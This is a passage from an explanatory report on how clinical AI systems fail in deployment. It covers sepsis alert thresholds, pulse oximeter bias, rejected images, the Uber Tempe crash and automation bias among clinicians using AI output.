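A test on stored records doesn't reveal this mistake, because the test, like the training, uses values that would not yet have reached the system at the time of prediction. Corbin and colleagues offered it as one explanation for why their twelve laboratory-test models scored lower on live data. Developers can avoid the mistake if the database records both when each value was measured and when it arrived in the system. They can then reconstruct exactly what the model would have received at any moment.

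### When live preparation differs from training

The squeezed ultrasound pictures also show why a benchmark can miss a fault in image preparation. Gao and colleagues trained and first tested their model on images that already had the proportions its input required, so squeezing and careful resizing gave the same result. A developer could therefore choose squeezing, get an excellent benchmark score, and discover the mistake only when using the model with another device.

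More training on local images didn't solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues retrained the model on two handheld images, its accuracy fell. Accuracy improved as they added more, but even with all 27 available images, the retrained model was not significantly better than the original.

Cleaning the training data creates a similar mismatch. If developers remove blank and badly exposed X-rays from the training set, the live pipeline needs the same filter, or the model will receive kinds of images that were not in its training data. Training images also age. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that researchers ideally count a mammogram as normal only after the woman's next screening, so a training set is usually several years old by the time it is ready. Hospitals keep upgrading their machines during that time.

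Silent running can expose such differences before they affect patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, and the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. The team then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The live data differed enough from the stored data that its threshold had to be reset.

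### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device overestimates saturation more often in patients with darker skin. An arterial blood test is more accurate but requires a needle, so most patients have only the oximeter reading.

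Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood tests in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients, about three times the 3.6% rate for white patients. The study used recorded race rather than measured skin colour and included only hospital patients ill enough to need the blood test, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere.

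The wrong reading then enters other calculations. UK hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to find patients who are getting worse. It adds 3 points for a saturation of 91% or less, 2 points for 92% or 93%, 1 point for 94% or 95%, and none above that. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%, the oximeter shows 94%, and the other measurements add 4 points. The correct total is 7, which triggers an emergency response, but the recorded total is 5, which triggers only an urgent review.

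The same reading can lower the total a second time, because NEWS2 adds 2 points for patients receiving oxygen, and a nurse who sees 94% is less likely to start it. The calculation is correct and 94% is a common reading, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

Errors in oximeter readings also affect machine-learning models that use them. A model can receive the same 94% reading for two patients whose true oxygen saturations differ. Testing may hide the problem. If the developers define deterioration as a later oximeter reading below 90%, a patient whose falsely high readings never fall below 90% doesn't count as having deteriorated. When the model fails to raise an alert for her, the test counts this as correct. To find the error, testers need an independent measure of oxygen saturation, such as a blood test, and separate results for patients with different skin tones.

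Manufacturers usually summarise an oximeter's accuracy by squaring its errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A figure of 3 percentage points or less meets the standard that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises. A single overall figure can hide a poor result in a smaller group. If the typical error were 1.5 points for 85% of readings and 4 points for the other 15%, all from people with dark skin, the overall figure would be about 2.1, and the device would pass. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so the figure can't show that the readings are too high.

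Newer devices may be better. Philips (2026) reports an overall figure of 1.6% for a sensor that the FDA cleared in July, with a difference of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups. The company makes this claim in a press release, based on studies that lower people's oxygen under controlled conditions, while patients on a ward may have cold hands, poor circulation or an older sensor.

The FDA first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends that manufacturers test their devices across the range of skin pigmentation and state on the label if a device performs comparably across that range. The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA has made the final version a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize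 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Even the final FDA guidance would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement. It would also exclude general wellness and sports devices, as Healthcare IT News reported in *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A home-monitoring program that takes readings from a fitness watch could therefore have the same problem.

### Patients whose images the software rejects

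Rejecting bad images improves a model's accuracy on those that remain, but the patients whose images were rejected still need an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Thai clinics that used a Google system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

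The system's filter worked as designed and rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Nurses often worked in rooms that they could not darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. A patient with a rejected photograph was supposed to see a specialist, which could mean another day off work and a long journey.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and estimated the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease at about 91%. Roughly three in ten patients received a referral to a specialist, including people whose photographs the software could not grade, and such a referral protects patients only if they attend.

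A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 patients with the disease come for screening, the software rejects the photographs of 20, and the model finds 95% of the disease in the rest. It detects 76 of the 80. If half of the rejected patients attend a follow-up appointment, and the specialist finds the disease in all 10 of them, the programme detects 86 of the 100:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.86

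The model's reported sensitivity would be 95%, but sensitivity across all patients is 86%. If nobody attended the follow-up, sensitivity across all patients would be 76%, and the reported figure would still be 95%. Raising attendance from 50% to 90% would increase sensitivity across all patients to 94%, while a perfect model would increase it only to 90%.

The 86% may be too high, because it was calculated as if disease were equally common in both groups. Older people with cataracts are harder to photograph and may well have more eye disease. If disease were one and a half times as common among the rejected patients, about 27 of every 100 patients with disease would be in the rejected group, and overall detection would fall to about 83%.

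Published accuracy figures often leave such patients out. Blum and colleagues started with 28,016 mammograms and excluded 4,256 because the AI could not read images from one site's machine. They excluded another 485 because of other technical problems or incomplete images, bringing the total excluded to about 17%. Radiologists had read all of these mammograms, so no woman missed her screening, but a programme that relied on the AI would need another way to screen these women.

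A less strict filter can increase the amount of disease found, even if it lowers the model's measured performance. In the example, suppose the software accepted half of the 20 rejected photographs and the model found only 70% of the disease in them. The model would find 7 cases, compared with the 5 that follow-up had found among the same patients, and overall detection would rise from 86% to 88%. But the other 3 patients would receive a negative result and might not return for a year, whereas a patient with a rejected photograph knows that she still needs an examination.

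## Errors introduced between the model's score and the message

Even when the input is good and the score is accurate, the person at the end of the pipeline can receive the wrong message or none. Ordinary software rules determine what happens to a score, and hospitals often set these rules themselves.

### How a score becomes an alert

A sepsis warning tool may give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on vital signs, blood results and other entries in the record. The score is often not a percentage risk, though it looks like one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a nine-hospital test of a model made by Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records. It notes that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

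Recalibration converts scores into probabilities that match local patients' outcomes. If 20 of every 100 patients with scores around 60 develop sepsis, the software changes 60 to 20%. The patients stay in the same order, but those who scored around 60 no longer trigger an alert if the threshold stays at 50.

The best threshold also depends on the patients. Dutta and colleagues found the best balance of sensitivity and specificity at a score of 9 across all patients, but at 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, more than a third of these admissions would have triggered an alert, and only about one in five of those patients had sepsis.

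A hospital may then combine the score with the output of another model. Suppose two models each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make their errors independently. If either one can raise the alert, sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 81%. Requiring both to agree instead gives a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%. Shared causes of error usually make the real gain smaller, as with the camera and laser detectors in fog.

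Other rules control repeated alerts. A patient whose score stayed above the threshold all day would trigger 96 alerts, so hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Suppose pain after an operation raises a patient's heart rate and causes a false alarm at 8:00, and signs of a real infection appear at noon. With an eight-hour mute, staff receive no new alert until 16:00.

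Finally, the software has to send the alert to somebody. If it goes to the doctor who admitted the patient, that doctor may have gone home. If the software sends alerts in hourly batches, some arrive almost an hour late. How a message displays a probability also affects how people respond, but only if the message reaches the right person in time.

### What prevalence does to an alert

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the tool flags 90 of them and 90 of the other 900, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the other 990, and its positive predictive value falls to about 8%. A hospital that tests an alert in intensive care and then turns it on in every ward could see a similar drop if the disease is rarer in the other wards, even though the model hasn't changed.

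The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For this tool, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Odds of 1 to 9 (a prevalence of 10%) become 9 to 9, or 50%. Odds of 1 to 99 (a prevalence of 1%) become 9 to 99, or about 8%.

Recalibration for a new population can use the same arithmetic. If a score corresponded to a 50% risk where 10% of patients had the disease, it corresponds to about an 8% risk where 1% do. This assumes that patients with the disease get a similar spread of scores in both places, and that patients without it do too. That often isn't true. For example, patients without sepsis at a specialist hospital may be very ill with something else, and more of them will trigger false alarms.

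### One threshold for two groups

A single threshold can also work differently for different groups of patients. Suppose a model's scores run 10 points lower in group B than in group A, perhaps because an oximeter overestimates group B's oxygen levels. Each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick. In group A, the scores of sick patients are spread evenly from 40 to 90 and those of healthy patients from 10 to 60. In group B, the ranges are 30 to 80 and 0 to 50. The hospital uses a threshold of 45 for everyone.

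| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 270 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 44% |

The tool misses three times as many sick patients in group B as in the other group. The AUROC wouldn't show this difference because it measures how well the model ranks patients within each group, and it is 0.92 in both. The positive predictive value is even more misleading because it makes the tool look better for group B.

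Lowering group B's threshold to 35 would give both groups the same sensitivity but cause 180 more false alarms. If the oximeter is the cause, a more accurate oximeter would be a better solution, because the wrong readings also affect other decisions.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by age. The researchers ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model flagged 67% of sepsis patients over 69 but only 35% of those under 34. Its AUROC was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75), as was its positive predictive value (23% versus 14%).

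Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the 35% is uncertain. Their low scores are partly correct, because sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. A perfectly calibrated model would still give younger patients lower scores on average, so a single threshold could miss a larger share of their sepsis cases. Even after recalibration, the hospital would have to decide whether to lower the threshold for younger patients, based on how many extra false alarms it will accept for each additional case it finds.

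### Two cancer models in sequence

Some pipelines use a threshold on one model's score to decide which cases go to a second model. *A pan-cancer deep learning platform for prognostic prediction of metastatic progression* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline, HistoMet. Its first model predicts from a slide of a tumour whether the cancer will spread. If the score is above the threshold, a second model predicts where it will spread: to the lymph nodes, soft tissue, brain or liver. The pipeline therefore gives one of five answers, including "no spread".

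Chen and colleagues compared HistoMet with three other systems. For each system, they set the first threshold to catch about 95% of the cancers that later spread. The systems had similar sensitivity at this stage but differed substantially in end-to-end macro-F1. F1 is high only if both sensitivity and positive predictive value are high. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the five answers, so a rare answer such as "brain" counts as much as a common one.

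One reason for the difference is that sensitivity depends only on how many cancers a model misses. Two first models can each catch 95% of cancers and still send very different numbers of harmless tumours to the second model, which must name a site for every case it receives. HistoMet's first model sent on fewer harmless tumours than the competing models did at the same sensitivity.

Of 6,857 cases, the first model correctly stopped 1,409 tumours that did not spread and wrongly stopped 168 that did. It sent the second model 2,836 tumours that spread and 2,444 that did not. The whole pipeline was right in about 56% of cases, or roughly 3,820. The counts imply that the 2,444 false positives made up about 80% of the roughly 3,030 errors, and that about 420 errors were wrong sites. A perfect second model would have raised end-to-end accuracy only to about 62%.

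A program that answered "no spread" every time would also have been right in 56% of cases, but it would never have found a cancer that spreads, and its macro-F1 would have been very low, compared with HistoMet's 61%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge such a pipeline. When Chen and colleagues lowered the target sensitivity to 90%, end-to-end results improved for all four systems because the first model let through fewer harmless tumours. But it also missed more of the cancers that spread, which may be the worse mistake for a patient.

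### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* that Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

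Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise. The definition can make a large difference. When Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on one set of patients with three standard definitions, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

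A later study showed that timing mattered even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, where a committee had set the threshold at 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the sensitivity 79%. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the sensitivity to 38%. With only those made before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, the sensitivity fell to 20% and the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

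The model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score can rise, and the software then warns the doctor about a patient she is already treating. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that other data in the record also reflected doctors' suspicions. Early predictions also have fewer test results to work with, which probably explains some of the fall. But a model that can't identify patients before their doctors do is of little use as an early warning. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

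In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, and more than 100 were still using the original. According to Dutta and colleagues, a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

The largest evaluation so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

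| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value than Michigan, because its specificity was 96%, compared with Michigan's 83%. Michigan's site is a specialist hospital with more complex patients, which may be why the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

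The last row of the table comes from a rule about blood tests. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If these patients were counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would be about 42% instead of 60%. Doctors may already have been treating many of them, so the harm could be smaller than that drop suggests. But a slow laboratory would leave more patients without a usable score.

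The new version depends less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (a test for infection), the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But in Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, so their conclusion that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis seems too strong.

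The number of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues first used only the highest score from each hospital stay and found an AUROC of 0.86, with about six false alarms for every correct one. They then checked each hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

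They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute can then silence a later, useful alert. But muting also removes repeats after a correct first alert, when staff already know about the patient, so the 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest were still false.

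The 0.62 is also lower than other researchers have found. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of a prediction. Their hospitals had retrained the model, while Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so giving higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis occurs, does not raise a model's AUROC.

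None of these three 2026 studies measured whether version 2 saves lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. But hospitals that introduce alerts often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. The result also doesn't show whether this model helps, or at what threshold.

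### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the car's software interpreted its sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
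| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The classifier never recognised a woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian, and the software that used its output made the mistake much worse. This software predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. As a result, it treated her as a new, stationary object several times.

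Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history might not have been enough. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, the software used her recent positions, but it also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as WNYC noted in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

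The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 m/s², with braking increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At its travelling speed, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped the car in time without an emergency manoeuvre.

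Uber's software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away. An emergency rule then held back the planned braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently without need.

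When the delay ended, about 0.2 seconds remained before impact. If the allowed braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake as hard as possible. The car could already not have stopped in time when the delay began, so removing the delay would not have prevented the collision, but earlier and harder braking would have reduced the impact speed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

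The delay and the braking limits worked as Uber had designed them, so testing each rule against its specification would not have revealed the danger. Simulating a person crossing away from a crosswalk and checking whether the car stopped probably would have revealed it.

The operator's inattention was a separate failure. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

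An attentive operator might have saved the woman's life, but the software would still have discarded the tracking history and delayed braking the next time someone crossed in the same way. The software also relied on the operator to take over during the one-second delay, but the warning was due to sound only after that second had passed.

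## How people respond to correct and incorrect AI output

A message can reach the right person in time and still lead to a wrong decision. Over-reliance means following AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Automation bias produces over-reliance. It can lead a radiologist to report a tumour because the software marked one, or to overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, which leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it would help them.

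Counting how often people agree with an AI's wrong answers can overstate automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment on breast imaging, counted a trainee doctor's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. To exclude mistakes the trainees would have made anyway, researchers need to know how the same trainees do on the same cases without the AI.

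### The accuracy of a person and an AI together

The formula used earlier for two stages of a pipeline also works when the later stage is a person:

team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(person right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person right | AI wrong)

"Person right" means that the person's decision after seeing the output is correct. Suppose readers decide correctly in 97% of cases when the AI is right and in 45% when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, readers decide correctly in about 92% of all cases (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.918). If the AI is right 70% of the time, they decide correctly in about 81% (0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.814).

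If the same readers are right 85% of the time on their own, the better AI raises their accuracy and the worse one lowers it, even though they respond to both in the same way. An AI that is right about 77% of the time would leave their accuracy unchanged.

The team is more accurate than the AI alone in both examples, but it would be less accurate if the AI were right more than about 94% of the time, because the readers would then introduce more errors than they corrected. If these readers checked an AI that was 98% accurate, the team's accuracy would be 96%.

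The 97% and the 45% can vary in practice. An AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where people also struggle. A reader who has seen a tool get everything right for months may also check it less carefully, so the 45% could fall as the AI improves.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

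| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

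We should be somewhat cautious about the size of the drop. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in real systems.

A realistic error rate would also hide much of the problem. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. With 5% wrong, the figures would be 77% and 80%. The gap would shrink from about 10 percentage points to 4, although each wrong suggestion would mislead the inexperienced radiologists just as easily.

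A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), used a real product and did include readings without it. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst).

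The three least experienced readers rated these harmless features 30 times in all. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings without the software but in only 7 with it, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software. The middle group's count of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance.

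The same software helped the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans the drop could also be due to chance. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are among the people scanned. At least half of the test cases contained an aneurysm, compared with about 2% of the general population. In routine use, most of the software's marks could well be false, and a trainee who ordered a further scan for each one could order many unnecessary scans.

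All three groups read faster with the software, by about a quarter on average. Some of that gain is presumably real efficiency. But readers told Kim and colleagues that the software encourages complacency, and many were not worried about aneurysms it might miss, because they assumed the manufacturer had made it very sensitive.

In an eye-tracking study described by Sánchez, ten NHS breast-screening readers each examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 39% is a poor guide to sensitivity in ordinary screening. Still, a missing mark, unlike a false one, gives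 readers nothing to inspect and no reason to look again.

### When help outweighs harm

The studies above contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) used a more typical sample of 1,672 sets of X-rays from consecutive injured children at a German hospital. Three trainee doctors recorded a diagnosis for each child, then saw the AI's result and could revise the diagnosis.

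The AI led the trainees to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The AI alone was right in 87% of cases, the trainees alone in about 87.5%, and the two together in about 90%. Together they could do better than either alone because the trainees and the AI made some of their mistakes on different children.

The trainees mostly changed their minds when they had been unsure at first. Changing their minds in those cases is sensible if the AI is reliable on the cases they find difficult, but the AI isn't always reliable there. It detected fractures in 92% of the children who had them, but only 17 of 25 fractures of the radial condyle, a part of the elbow where a missed break can cause lasting deformity. A doctor who learns to trust the software on wrists, where it caught 97%, could be misled on an elbow.

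Despite the study's title, the trainees read the X-rays afterwards, without time pressure. They also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. In a busy emergency department, they might see the X-ray and the AI's diagnosis at the same time, and the 1.5% could then be higher.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to fill in the team formula with numbers. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI that sorted each slide into one of four categories, from normal to invasive cancer. Thirty-nine slides contained invasive cancer, so there were 312 AI-assisted readings of cancer slides. The published figures imply the following counts.

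| AI's answer on the cancer slides | Readings | Pathologist recognised the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 264 | 248 (94%) |
| Wrong | 48 | 29 (60%) |
| All | 312 | 277 (89%) |

Because the table contains only cancers, the formula gives sensitivity rather than accuracy: 0.846 × 0.939 + 0.154 × 0.604 = 0.89. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 85%, and the unaided pathologists 83%. The pathologists also rejected all three of the AI's false cancer diagnoses.

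In 19 readings, both the AI and the pathologist missed the cancer. Automation bias may explain only 5 of these, in which the pathologist had recognised the cancer without the AI. Most of the other 14 were hard for anyone to read because the tissue was crushed or cut at an angle.

In the other 16 missed readings, the AI had correctly identified cancer and the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis. (The paper describes 15 of these, so its counts are off by one.) Under-reliance on the AI therefore accounted for about three times as many missed cancers as the AI's clearly harmful influence. A hospital that told its pathologists to be more sceptical of the AI in response to this study might well miss more cancers.

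### What experience protects against

Experience seems to help most when the AI marks something that an expert can inspect and recognise as normal. A neuroradiologist has seen thousands of vessel loops, while a trainee may not have seen enough to judge whether the software's mark is wrong. However, Kim and colleagues tested only three very experienced readers, so they could have missed a moderate effect on experts.

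Experts had more trouble with the BI-RADS ratings. Choosing between neighbouring categories is partly a matter of judgement, and a wrong suggestion only one step away can look reasonable. Experience didn't prevent errors on the difficult throat slides either, but it made them less serious. Where the AI missed a cancer, two specialists chose high-grade dysplasia, a serious precancerous change. Two less specialised colleagues accepted much milder diagnoses from the AI, including normal tissue. The AI had displayed low confidence on all six cancers it missed, but this evidently wasn't enough to warn them.

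General training about AI may not be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six written cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained serious planted errors, and these doctors reasoned worse than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm from the errors.

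Doctors may follow wrong AI advice partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. People who are unsure tend to take advice, and doctors have good reasons to listen to more knowledgeable colleagues.

A person's reason for going along with the output also matters. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their ratings after seeing the AI's. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. A trainee can still reject a bad suggestion after looking at the image again,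 but probably won't if they merely feel reassured.

A doctor can also follow output without believing it. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Radiographers in the chest X-ray trial similarly went along with flags they suspected were false. This complicates a remedy proposed in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, in which Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. That may be true when accountability makes them check more carefully, but if they fear blame mainly for ignoring the AI, accountability could have the opposite effect.

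### Members of the public and medical chatbots

In the studies discussed so far, the AI received its input directly from a scanner or a case file. When members of the public ask a chatbot for medical advice, they also have to decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Participants used one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

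When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

The researchers also searched the conversations, which showed roughly where the correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. One reason is that people left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

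An even larger loss came afterwards, when about half of the people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones, as only 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

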